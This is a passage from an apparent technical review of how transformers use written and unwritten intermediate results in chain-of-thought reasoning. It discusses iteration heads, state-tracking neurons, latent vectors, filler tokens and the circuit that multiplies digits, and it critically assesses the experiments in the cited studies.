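| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
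| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head, although it uses two attention heads and both MLPs. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's automaton construction, attention retrieves the input, while the previous state is already at the newest position. Only the second MLP depends on the rule F, so a different task requires a different second MLP but can use the same lookup.

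### What the trained models did

Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on inputs of 1 to 32 tokens. Besides parity, they used a copying task, in which each state is the current input, and a polynomial task with the rule F(s, x) = sx + 1, with arithmetic modulo 11. When the model trained on parity was writing states, its attention patterns matched the design. The first head put almost all of its weight on the end-of-input token, and the second put almost all of its weight on the next input. For inputs of a given length, the patterns hardly changed with the values of the bits, so the heads were selecting by position rather than content.

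The researchers then intervened on the attention weights. When they forced both heads to follow the ideal pattern, with all other weights at zero, accuracy stayed perfect, so the model needs no other attention routes. When they stopped the first head from attending to the end-of-input token, or the second from attending to the next input, performance fell to near chance, though they give no exact figures. This drop is expected for parity if the model uses the circuit, because a model that has the previous state but not the next bit can only guess. Backup heads, which complicate ablations in larger models, aren't an issue here because each layer has only one head.

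In another experiment, Cabannes and colleagues trained a model on copying, then trained only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. This supports the claim that the second MLP computes F while attention handles the lookup. In other models the division was less clear, with F spread over the second MLP, parts of the second attention layer and the output matrix.

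The copying experiment also suggests that the MLP gets the previous state from the last written token, whose embedding is already in the residual stream. Copying the input doesn't require the previous state, so the task didn't train the attention heads to retrieve it. Yet after the change to the second MLP, the model could compute parity, which depends on that state at every step. Changing one written state and checking whether the next one flips would test this more directly, but Cabannes and colleagues don't report such a test.

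### Transfer and alternative circuits

A lookup that doesn't depend on the task should carry over to new tasks. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by training models on the polynomial task for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then switching them to parity. The models reused the circuit and solved parity after fewer than 30 further epochs, while models trained only on parity needed about 1,000. These results are averages over 100 runs on inputs of up to 16 tokens.

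Parity takes longer to learn than the polynomial task, even though it is simpler. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity has too many possible solutions, which pull training in different directions. The order of the bits doesn't matter for parity, so a model can also count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. Order does matter in the polynomial task, where the inputs 2 and 3 give the states 1 and 4, but 3 and 2 give 1 and 3. This leaves fewer alternatives to going through the inputs one by one.

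Training doesn't always produce the same circuit. The first head almost always learned to find the end-of-input token, except when the inputs were very short. The second head varied more, especially in models with small embeddings, where subtracting positions is hard to learn. Some of these models worked around this by using the first layer to copy each input into the hidden state of the next position, so that every position held two inputs. The second head then only had to attend to every other position, and the model used whichever of the two inputs was relevant. The head could therefore attend to the position of one input and retrieve its neighbour.

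A transformer with a single layer also learned to write correct parity states, so it must have used a different circuit. On the polynomial task, two layers with a chain of thought did clearly better than one layer or than two layers without a chain of thought. In a larger model with three layers and two heads per layer, Cabannes and colleagues found a similar attention pattern spread over several heads and layers. A pretrained model is therefore unlikely to have one head that does the whole lookup.

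### Does the iteration head fetch earlier results?

In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe iteration heads differently, as heads that focus on tokens the model has already generated and carry intermediate results forward. Their example is a loop counter in which the head attends to "Step 4" to generate "Step 5".

In the circuit that Cabannes and colleagues found, the first head reads the end-of-input token and the second reads an input from the prompt. Neither has to read a written state, because the previous state is the last token the model wrote and reaches the second MLP through the residual stream. Their experiments don't include a loop counter. Pan and colleagues are right that the trace takes over the role of a recurrent network's state, but attention doesn't carry that state from one step to the next.

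The difference matters for interpreting ablations. Blocking the second head's attention to the next input destroys accuracy because the model no longer has access to the bit it has to process. Someone who believed that this head fetches earlier results would take this loss of accuracy as proof that the model looks up its own reasoning.

The circuit can do without such a lookup because, in these tasks, each state fits in one token, each step needs only the latest state, and no other tokens separate consecutive states. These conditions often fail in ordinary reasoning. In the earlier arithmetic example, other tokens stand between the 5 and the 6. A long number may also take up several tokens, in which case the last one contains only part of the result.

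The same input can also require a lookup if the model uses a different algorithm. The parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 can be computed in pairs: the first two bits give 1, the last two give 0, and these results together give 1. If the model writes the results in this order, then at the final step it has just written the 0, and the first result is one position further back. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses computations with this kind of tree structure. In the model it studies, training concentrates attention almost entirely on the two values that each intermediate result combines. These are inputs at the lowest level and earlier results further up. Merrill and Sabharwal's tape and Wen and colleagues' walk through a graph need lookups for a related reason, since a step there may depend on something the model wrote long before.

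### How training produces a lookup

Several papers have since used simplified transformers to prove that training can produce such circuits. Kim and Suzuki, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder version of parity, in which only some of the bits count and the model has to learn which. Without intermediate results to train on, any standard gradient-based method needs many updates. A one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if the training data include the intermediate parities and the model is always given the correct earlier ones while it learns the next.

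*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of named variables. A problem might contain the clauses "b = a + 3" and "c = b + 4", with sums taken modulo 6, and the model writes "a = 2", then "b = 5", then "c = 3". The transformer has one layer and no positional information, and it represents each clause as one vector. To write "c = 3", it attends from "b = 5" to the clause in the problem that uses b, "c = b + 4". It selects that clause by content, unlike the iteration head, which selects by position.

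This model has no residual connection around its attention layer, so everything the MLP receives has to come through attention. The head must split its weight between the clauses "c = b + 4" and "b = 5". Because "b = 5" is the newest clause, the head attends to its own position for the current state rather than to an earlier one. In a standard transformer, the residual connection would deliver "b = 5" without attention.

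Huang and colleagues also proved how far the learned lookup extends to longer problems. In the addition example, a model trained on chains of one and two steps can solve much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. If each step instead applies an arbitrary permutation of a set of items, the model can solve chains only a constant factor longer than those in training.

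The reason is that training forces the head to attend more precisely for addition modulo 6 than for permutations of five items. In addition modulo 6, only one operation turns a 2 into a 5, so attending to the wrong clause usually gives the wrong result. With five items, 24 of the 120 permutations send the second item to the fourth place, so a head that attends to the wrong clause will often get the right result anyway, and training puts less pressure on it to focus. Imprecise attention does little harm in short problems, but in long ones many irrelevant clauses compete for attention. Huang and colleagues showed that the model can overcome this limit by training on its own solutions to problems of increasing length, each time doubling the length it can solve.

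Permutation problems matter for theory because a transformer probably can't solve those with five or more items at every length without written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that suitable weights exist, and Huang and colleagues proved that training can find such weights in their model. But they had to simplify the setup considerably, training the MLP before the attention layer and fixing most of the attention parameters at zero.

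Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, trained both parts together to see which one the model learns first. Their sequences list L permutations, or actions, then a starting state and then the state after each action. Because L is fixed, the next action is always L positions back from the newest token. The model can learn this distance directly and needs no extra layer to work out where the input ended. The attention head can retrieve only actions, because they set the value vectors of all states to zero. They note that a more general model could use a second head to copy the previous state, but theirs doesn't need one because that state is already at the position that makes the prediction.

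Three quantities describe the state of training. A is the average share of attention on the correct action, and starts at 1/L. R measures how well the model's learned rule for each action matches the correct permutation, and S measures how much it resembles the permutations for the other actions. Both start at zero. If g is the number of possible actions, the equations have the form

dA/dα = cK · A(1 − A)(R − S),
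dR/dα = c · (A + (1 − A)/g),
dS/dα = c · (1 − A)/g,

where α is training time, K is a positive constant, and c is a positive factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

At first, R equals S, so nothing pushes attention toward the correct action and A doesn't change. R and S both grow, because the model is learning a blend of all the actions in the sequence. Subtracting the third equation from the second shows that R − S grows at the rate cA, which is slow while A is small. As R − S grows, attention eventually shifts toward the correct action and A rises, which makes R − S grow faster and raises A further. The model therefore learns a crude version of the rule before it learns the lookup, and the two then improve together. In simulations with 100 different starting points, all three quantities closely followed the predicted curves.

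The accuracy of the final answer rises much more abruptly than the accuracy of single steps, because the model has to get through the whole chain. With N possible states and an accuracy of ρ per step, Forner and colleagues estimate the chance of a correct final state as

((N − 1)/N) · ((Nρ − 1)/(N − 1))ᴸ + 1/N.

For ten states and 20 steps, a model that is 90% accurate per step gets the final state right about 19% of the time, and one that is 99% accurate per step gets it right about 82% of the time. A gradual improvement in lookup and calculation can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Forner and colleagues caution that their model is far simpler than a standard transformer, and that other models may learn in a different order.

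Models may also learn to write correct steps and to use them for the answer at separate stages. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments with transformers trained from scratch on formal tasks such as comparing, sorting and composing. For a period early in training, the models' answers didn't follow from the traces they wrote, but the answers later became consistent with them.

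## State held in neurons and in unwritten hidden activations

A lookup brings items together but doesn't compute what follows from them. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied the part of the network that does this computation. They found that late MLP layers strongly influenced the next written state, while single attention heads had little influence. This seems to conflict with the idea that a model reads its own trace through attention.

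### Neurons that compute the next state

Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers on a permutation task. The inputs m₁, m₂ and so on come from A5, the group of 60 permutations of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. The state qᵢ is the combined effect of the first i inputs,

qᵢ = mᵢ · qᵢ₋₁.

Rotating the first three items by one place is one of these permutations. If the inputs are three such rotations, the states are the items rotated by one place, then by two places, then back in their original order. The prompt lists all the inputs, and the model writes the state after each input as a single token.

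To find out which components matter, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They took a prompt whose next state is q and another whose next state is q′, and replaced the output of one MLP layer or attention head in the first run with its output from the second. If P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities before and after the patch, the effect is

½ [ (P₁(q′) − P₀(q′)) / P₀(q′) + (P₀(q) − P₁(q)) / P₁(q) ].

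Suppose a patch raises the probability of q′ from 0.01 to 0.50 and lowers that of q from 0.98 to 0.49. The first term is 49 and the second is 1, so the effect, their average, is 25. Both terms are relative changes, so a tiny starting probability can dominate the score. The metric can rank components, but it doesn't measure each one's share of the answer.

The largest effects came from the first MLP at the position of the next input, and from late MLPs at the newest position. Zhang and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to show which tokens score highest at that point. The last of the 12 MLPs accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score.

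An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

MLP(x) = Σⱼ f(x · kⱼ) vⱼ.

Neuron j compares the vector x with its own vector kⱼ, the function f turns the result into an activation, and the neuron adds vⱼ scaled by that activation. A5 has 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of an input and a previous state, and 60 of them lead to any given next state. If the network has learned the automaton behind the task, those 60 combinations should activate the same neurons.

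Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing the sets of active neurons, N and N′, for two prompts:

compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, if both prompts lead to the same state,
distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, if they lead to different states.

If two prompts each activate ten neurons and share eight of them, compression is 8/12, or 0.67. Both metrics averaged close to 1 at every step, so the active neurons depended almost entirely on the resulting state. This held for two other groups of 60 elements and for a larger model.

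Zhang and colleagues also assigned 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a particular state, but this is weaker evidence. Their algorithm ranked combinations by the neuron's activation multiplied by how strongly vⱼ promotes the resulting state, and a neuron qualified if 12 of its top 60 combinations led to the same state. A neuron that fired equally for all 3,600 combinations could therefore get a perfect score, as long as its output favoured one state.

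### What attention and the trace supply

As in the iteration head, the last written token supplies the neurons with the previous state, and attention fetches the next input from the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the newest position from attending to that input, a probe's accuracy at identifying the input in the middle and later layers fell from above 0.9 to nearly 0.

Several heads may deliver the same input, in which case patching one of them changes little. Patching a late MLP, by contrast, inserts a result that already includes whatever the heads delivered. The small effect of patching single heads therefore doesn't show that the network can do without attention.

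*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) cites the study as evidence that models maintain and update a state internally. The neurons update the state, but the last MLP can't maintain it from one step to the next. That MLP comes after the final attention layer, so no later position can read its output from the cache. Its output affects the next step only through the token the model writes. Earlier MLPs can also pass results on through the cache.

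Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the written states by putting false ones into the trace. The model's predictions stayed almost perfect when only states before the latest one were false, but accuracy fell to 0.017 when the latest state was false.

We would expect roughly this result if the model relies on the written state. Applying the same permutation to two different states always gives two different results, so a model that correctly continued from a false state would never write the original answer. But random guessing among 60 states would also give an accuracy of 0.017. To tell whether the model relied on the false state or answered at random, one would have to count how often it wrote the state that follows from the false one.

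Training on traces with a false latest state raised accuracy on such traces to 0.896. The trained model must get the correct state from somewhere other than the last token, possibly from the position just before it. If the trace should contain q₁, q₂, q₃ and someone replaces q₃, the model still computes the correct q₃ at the position of q₂, and the cache there may contain it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by stopping the newest position from reading that earlier position in the last layer. A probe's accuracy for the correct next state, measured after the last MLP, fell from above 0.9 to nearly 0. Blocking the same attention made little difference in a model trained without false states. Training on traces with false states thus seems to have added a route through the cached hidden state. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers measured the effect with a probe rather than on the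 model's answers.

### Several steps in one pass

A model can also compute a few states without writing them. Zhang and colleagues trained models on traces that left out intermediate states at random, then probed the newest position. They could read the next state and the two after it, and the more distant states became readable in later layers. When they suppressed the next state, they could no longer read the one after it. The model therefore seems to compute the states one after another in successive layers. The fixed number of layers limits this to a few steps.

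The circuit also failed on sequences longer than those in training. A model trained on up to 20 inputs got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors at any of these lengths. Beyond the training length, the model increasingly activated the wrong neurons, even though the transition rule is the same at every step and a learned table of transitions should still apply. A faulty lookup of the next input could explain this, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

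### Results passed on as vectors

In a latent chain of thought, such as Coconut's, continuous vectors replace some or all of the written steps. The positions of these vectors contain no words, but the cache still holds their keys and values, which attention can read like any others.

Liang and Pan studied a related method called CODI, which trains one model to work in two modes. In one mode it writes out the steps, and in the other it produces a fixed number of vectors and then answers. Training pushes the hidden state just before the answer to be the same in both modes.

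The task was the polynomial rule from the iteration-head experiments, with arithmetic modulo 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, or 16 modulo 50. The model had three layers and produced six vectors between a start marker and an end marker. The intermediate result never appeared as a token, but a probe could read it from each of the six vectors with accuracy close to 1.

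Liang and Pan then blocked the answer position from attending to the vectors and both markers in every layer. On problems the model otherwise got right, accuracy fell to 3.8%, where chance is 2%. The answer position could still attend to the 3, 4 and 5 in the prompt, so direct access to those numbers wasn't enough. Next, they left one of the blocked positions open at a time.

| Only position left open | Accuracy |
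|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 97% |
| Vector 3 | 94% |
| Vector 4 | 80% |
| Vector 5 | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 28% |
| End marker | 4% |

Any one of the first four vectors is nearly sufficient by itself, so blocking only one would probably have had little effect. Probe results can be misleading, because a probe can read the 13 almost perfectly from the sixth vector, but the model gets only 28% of answers right when it has to rely on that position.

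Liang and Pan tested whether these positions determine the answer by swapping hidden states between problems with the same last input. With the inputs 2, 4 and 5, for instance, the intermediate result is 9 and the answer is 46. Swapping the state at the start marker made the model give the other problem's answer in 90% of cases. Swapping it at the first vector did so in 80% of cases, and at the fifth in 0.5%.

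The start marker has the largest effect in this test but is almost useless as the only open position. This is probably because the model computes the vectors from the state there, and the answer position then reads the vectors. An early swap changes everything that follows, while a late one leaves the original value in the earlier vectors. The last input reaches the answer by another route. If an experimenter corrupts it, restoring the vectors from a clean run doesn't help, but restoring the state at the answer position does.

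With four or more steps after the first input, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. The model could often still answer correctly because arithmetic modulo 50 discards much of the information about earlier states. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, whatever the previous state was. If the greatest factor an input shares with 50 is d, the step maps each group of d states to one result. Only 20 of the 49 possible inputs share no factor with 50, so most steps lose information.

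When the modulus was a prime such as 41, no step merged any states, accuracy dropped sharply, and the late intermediate result was no longer readable in the vectors. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many transitions merged states. In these small models, a few vectors could therefore carry one or two results reliably, but not a long history in which every step matters.

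### Access without attention

In CODI, the answer position has to fetch the intermediate result from the vectors. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models whose answer position hardly needs to do this. Their method, Abstract Token Curriculum, starts with easy problems and adds one vector at each harder level. It trains the model only on final answers, so it doesn't specify what the vectors should represent.

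One task showed the model two separate trees of the same shape and asked which of two nodes was connected to a given root. A two-layer model reached 99.9% accuracy with the vectors, while a model that answered directly got 48.3%, about the same as guessing. Gatmiry and colleagues replaced up to eight of the earlier vectors with random noise, let the model recompute the rest, and then restored the original last vector. Accuracy stayed at about 99%, but it fell sharply when they let the model build the last vector from the corrupted ones.

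They also kept one vector in the middle of the chain intact and corrupted all the earlier ones. The model could still rebuild the rest of the chain correctly. When they corrupted that vector too, both the next vector and the final answer were wrong. Each vector therefore carries the information the next step needs, much as each written state does in the permutation task.

Attention patterns fit this account. In the first layer, about half of the attention from the answer position went to the last vector and only 1.4% went to earlier ones. In these models the last vector is at the answer position, so its content is already in the residual stream. In a Coconut model trained for comparison, 17% went to earlier vectors. An unwritten result, like a written one, can thus reach the next computation with or without a lookup.

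Some latent chains of thought don't carry intermediate results. *The Weight of Silence* reports on a 14-billion-parameter chess model that chose a legal move 61% of the time after reinforcement learning. Replacing its latent vectors with random noise, or with one fixed vector for every board, made no detectable difference. Removing them hurt performance slightly, and replacing them with zeros cut the rate to 9%.

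The noise test shows that this last result doesn't prove the model stored its analysis of the board in the vectors, because noise contains no information about the board either. Presumably the later layers don't work properly when given exact zeros.

### Filler tokens

A model can also hold unwritten results in its hidden activations at ordinary tokens unrelated to those results. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters to solve problems with a row of dots in place of a chain of thought. In one task, the model received a list of digit pairs and had to decide whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10 in both places. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three pairs add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

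In the mechanism Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot's position attends to two of the inputs in one layer and adds them, so one of the dots gets 10 + 73 = 83. In the next layer, that dot's position searches the inputs for one that completes the sum and finds 27. The answer position then attends to all the dots and checks whether any found a match. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed on longer lists without them, even with five times as many training steps.

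Dots add positions for parallel computation, but they don't add depth as written values do, because every dot is the same token, fixed in advance. A fixed transformer therefore stays within TC⁰ even when the number of dots grows polynomially with the input. Zhang and colleagues' permutation task needs that depth. They also trained a transformer with pause tokens on this task, and it handled longer sequences than one without them but still failed as the length grew.

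Models learned to use the dots only when Pfau and colleagues also trained them on written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. Ordinary traces, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, weren't enough. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

Some later models do benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights. On short systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller when DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks. This makes sense if the model processes the question at the filler positions,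 because those positions can't attend to later text.

Brauer and colleagues found that in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position's attention to the question fell from about 16% to between 3% and 4% when there was filler in between. The filler received 13% of the attention with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. On the addition problems, the logit lens showed the first number at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

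To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the filler's cache entries from one problem into another. The two problems required different facts but added the same number to them. With a hundred dots, the copied entries moved the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler therefore affects the result but usually doesn't determine it, presumably because the model can still read the second problem's question.

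In the problems with two facts, transplanting activations at only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the full effect. Transplanting them at the other 41 positions had little effect.

Higher accuracy with filler isn't enough to show that the model stores anything in the filler positions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication, while GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did slightly worse. With Qwen3-235B, they also blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, and the gain remained on multiplication problems without worked examples. Those positions can't have computed anything about the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by shifting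 attention or positions. The cache transplants are much better evidence because they change only what the filler positions hold.

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler dots with a written chain of thought on the systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They treat this as a visual comparison on one task, not as proof of two different algorithms.

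### Partial products stored under other digits

Multiplication shows in more detail how attention can assemble an unwritten calculation. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers. The training data at first included the written steps, but the researchers removed more of them each round until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting model solved every test problem. When trained only on problems and answers, the same network got about 1% right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

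The numbers appear with their last digit first. If the digits are a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, the answer digit cₖ comes from

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k,
cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,
rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋,

where rₖ is the carry and r₋₁ is 0.

To multiply 8331 × 5015, the model receives the numbers with their digits reversed, as 1338 and 5105. The first answer digit is 1 × 5 = 5. For the second, 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, so the model writes 6 and has to carry 1. For the third, 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 18, and the carry makes 19, so the model writes 9.

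The written 6 is no help with the carry, because it is the last digit of 16 and would look the same if the sum had been 6 or 26. The model has to get the missing information from elsewhere. Bai and colleagues found that heads in the first layer attend to pairs of digits at various earlier positions, and heads in the second layer then attend to those positions:

| Position read for the third digit | Token there | Digit pairs that first-layer heads gathered there |
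|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 5 | 3 and 5 |
| b₂ | 0 | 3 and 1, 1 and 0 |
| c₀ | 5 | 3 and 5, 1 and 1 |

The bottom row supplies the products used to compute the carry. The 5 at c₀ is part of the written answer, but the second layer appears to read from that position two products that the 5 doesn't show. Someone looking only at the attention map might conclude that the model was looking up the 5.

Bai and colleagues describe the first layer as caching partial products. But a head that attends to two digits outputs the attention-weighted sum of their value vectors, which represents the pair rather than their product, so an MLP still has to multiply them. A probe in the second layer recovered the sum, including the carry, much more accurately than in the model that failed. However, the account of which positions store what is based on attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems. Replacing the cached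 state at b₂ and checking whether the third digit changes would test it directly.

Whether a model relies on attention or neurons is a separate question from whether it writes down its intermediate results. The permutation model relies heavily on both neurons and written states, while the multiplication model uses attention to gather products that never appear in its text. A model may therefore still use its trace when its MLPs have a large effect, and it may attend to a written token without reading that token.

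## Whether arithmetic results are read back or recomputed

After a model adds 2 and 3 and writes "B = 5", it can produce the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" by copying that digit or by adding 2 and 3 again. Both methods produce the same text unless the digit written for B is wrong.

Kudo and colleagues released their study of such problems in 2024 as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* and published it under its present title in 2026. In the earlier title, "think-to-talk" means that a model settles on an answer and then writes an explanation that leads to it, while "talk-to-think" means that it works out the answer as it writes. Recomputing is feasible on problems this short. Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 28 layers, solved 77.8% of them when it had to answer immediately, compared with 99.5% when it first wrote a line such as "B = 5".

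### When each value becomes readable

Kudo and colleagues used problems at five levels of difficulty, all with single-digit values, and showed the model three solved examples before each problem. In the full format, the trace restates every equation before solving it. At level 3, it repeats "A = 1 + B" and "B = 2 + 3", gives "B = 5", repeats "A = 1 + B", substitutes to get "A = 1 + 5" and ends with "A = 6".

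For every token position, layer and variable, they trained a separate linear classifier on hidden states from 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. The test problems shared no expressions, such as 2 + 3, with the training problems, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising results. They counted a variable as readable from the first position where the classifier for at least one layer exceeded 90% accuracy. The table shows the best accuracy at any position before the trace, for Qwen2.5-7B.

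| Level | Example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 | 35.8% | 100% | – |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A | 49.2% | 21.6% | – |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | 17.9% | 50.5% | – |
| 4 | Level 3 with an unneeded C = 4 + 5 | 17.2% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| 5 | A = 4 + B, B = 1 + C, C = 2 + 2 | 18.1% | 22.6% | 50.6% |

During the trace, accuracy rose to at least 94.7% for every variable that the answer depends on. At level 3 it was 100% for B, while the paper's tables disagree on whether it was 97.4% or 100% for A. Accuracy for each calculated value passed 90% only in the equation where the model wrote that value down. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern at level 3.

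The classifiers could not reliably read the 6 until the trace reached "A = 6". This is evidence against the idea that the model computes the 6 early, at the written 5 in "A = 1 + 5", and fetches it from there. The evidence is limited, because the 6 could be present earlier in a form the classifiers cannot read.

The scores before the trace are harder to interpret. Classifiers read values one calculation away from the prompt's digits with 36% to 51% accuracy, and values further away with only 17% to 23%. The model may have started to calculate while reading the problem. But at level 4 the classifiers read the unneeded C almost as well as B, so these scores don't simply reflect which values the problem requires. Five of the nine models had exactly 17.8% for A at level 3, which suggests that their classifiers just predicted the most common digit.

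### Replacing the states of one equation

Kudo and colleagues patched hidden states from one problem into another to find out which equations the answer depends on. Each patch covered the tokens of one equation in a block of four layers. In their example, they take states from "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4" (answer 7) and patch them into the model as it solves "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" (answer 6). The patch succeeds if the model writes 7 instead of 6.

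Patches in the trace changed the final answer, but patches in the prompt did not. The later equations in the trace influenced the answer most, and each written step depended on the one before it. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers while writing and the traces faithfully reflect this computation.

The failure of the prompt patches is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could fail even if the model works from the prompt. If a patch replaces only "B = 1 + 3" with "B = 2 + 4", such a model would compute 2 + 6 = 8, which matches neither the original answer nor the other problem's answer, 7. Counting how often the model writes 7 would therefore miss the patch's effect.

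In an appendix on memory and recomputation, Kudo and colleagues argue that the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depends on "B = 5" and not on "B = 2 + 3". If the model added the digits again, the 5 would depend on "B = 2 + 3" instead. Copying is also easier here, since it takes a single lookup and no arithmetic. But these patches replace whole hidden states, so they show where the model gets the value, not whether it reads the digit itself or other information stored with it.

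Where the model gets the 5 in "B = 5" seems to depend on what the trace repeats. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of problem and replaced its whole state at the end of the prompt's "B = 2 + 3", from layer 12 upwards. When the trace restated the equation, this never changed the B that the model wrote in a check on 40 pairs of problems. With the short trace "B = 5, A = 6", which leaves out the equation, replacing the state at that position changed the written B in 96% of pairs. The model apparently takes the 2 and 3 from the trace if they are there, and otherwise from the prompt.

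### Written values as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, argue that the values a model writes in its chain of thought work much like variables in a computer program. Later instructions in a program use whatever value a variable holds, so changing that value changes what they compute from it.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two tasks. One was long multiplication, with a trace that works through the problem digit by digit. The model was nearly perfect with the trace. Without it, the model began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on longer ones.

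The other task was to find the largest sum along a path from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, moving only right or down. The trace lists the best sum for every cell. If w is the number in a cell and s the best sum up to it, then

s(i, j) = max(s(i − 1, j), s(i, j − 1)) + w(i, j).

In one of the grids, the first row begins with 15 and 5 and the second with 41 and 61. The first row of the trace begins with 15 and 20, and the second with 56 and 117. To write 117, the model needs the 61 from the prompt, the 56 it has just written and the 20 from the row above. It therefore has to look up a value from further back in the trace, which the tasks for the iteration head never required.

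Zhu and colleagues first tested which parts of the multiplication trace matter by removing the words, so that "7*2=14, digit 5, carry 1" became "7*2 5 1". Models trained on the shorter traces did as well as before or slightly better, so the words around the results were not needed on these problems.

They then replaced the digits of each result with a single vector. For a multiplication step, the vector has ten entries for the digit and ten for the carry, with a 1 marking the value in each half and zeros elsewhere. A trained layer converts the vector into an input embedding. Multiplication accuracy stayed almost the same, but accuracy on 4-by-5 grids, where the vectors hold larger numbers, fell by 9%.

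These vectors are closer to written values than to the unwritten states in a latent chain of thought such as Coconut's. Training specifies which number each vector should represent, and the model receives the vector as an ordinary input at the first layer. The experiment shows that intermediate results don't have to be digits, but not that a model can do without explicit results.

The grids also show how little a model can calculate between two written values. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring cells on 5-by-5 grids, the model sometimes had to do three comparisons and additions where it had previously done one. It still handled results of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger numbers dropped to nearly zero. A model with this limit has to read back the earlier sums to calculate a late cell, because the cell depends on a series of comparisons too long to recompute from the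 grid.

### What happens when the values change

To test whether later steps use the written values, Zhu and colleagues changed one number in each trace at random. They deleted everything after it, so no later copy of the original value could conflict with the changed one, and let the model write the rest.

When the first carry in 8493 × 7 was changed from 2 to 4, for example, the model gave 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the changed carry implies. It used the written 4 even though the same line of the trace still contained 3 × 7 = 21, from which it could have worked out the correct carry.

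The paper gives a full breakdown for products of two four-digit numbers.

| Outcome | Number of edits |
|---|---|
| Final answer matches the edit | 7,383 |
| The model took a shortcut | 1,291 |
| It added the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| A partial product contradicted the written digits | 496 |
| It copied a partial product wrongly | 6 |
| Other errors | 56 |

The success rate is 73.8%, and shortcuts account for about half of the failures, mostly when one factor was 0 or 1. In 7967 × 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model used the 9 to compute the next digit but still gave the original product. Presumably it had learned that multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged, so it copied 7967 and ignored the digits it had just written.

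The 73.8% figure is not a reliable measure of how often the model reads values back. The model may have made the 767 addition errors after using the changed value correctly. Other edits were easy to follow because they changed the final product in the trace, which the model only has to copy into its answer.

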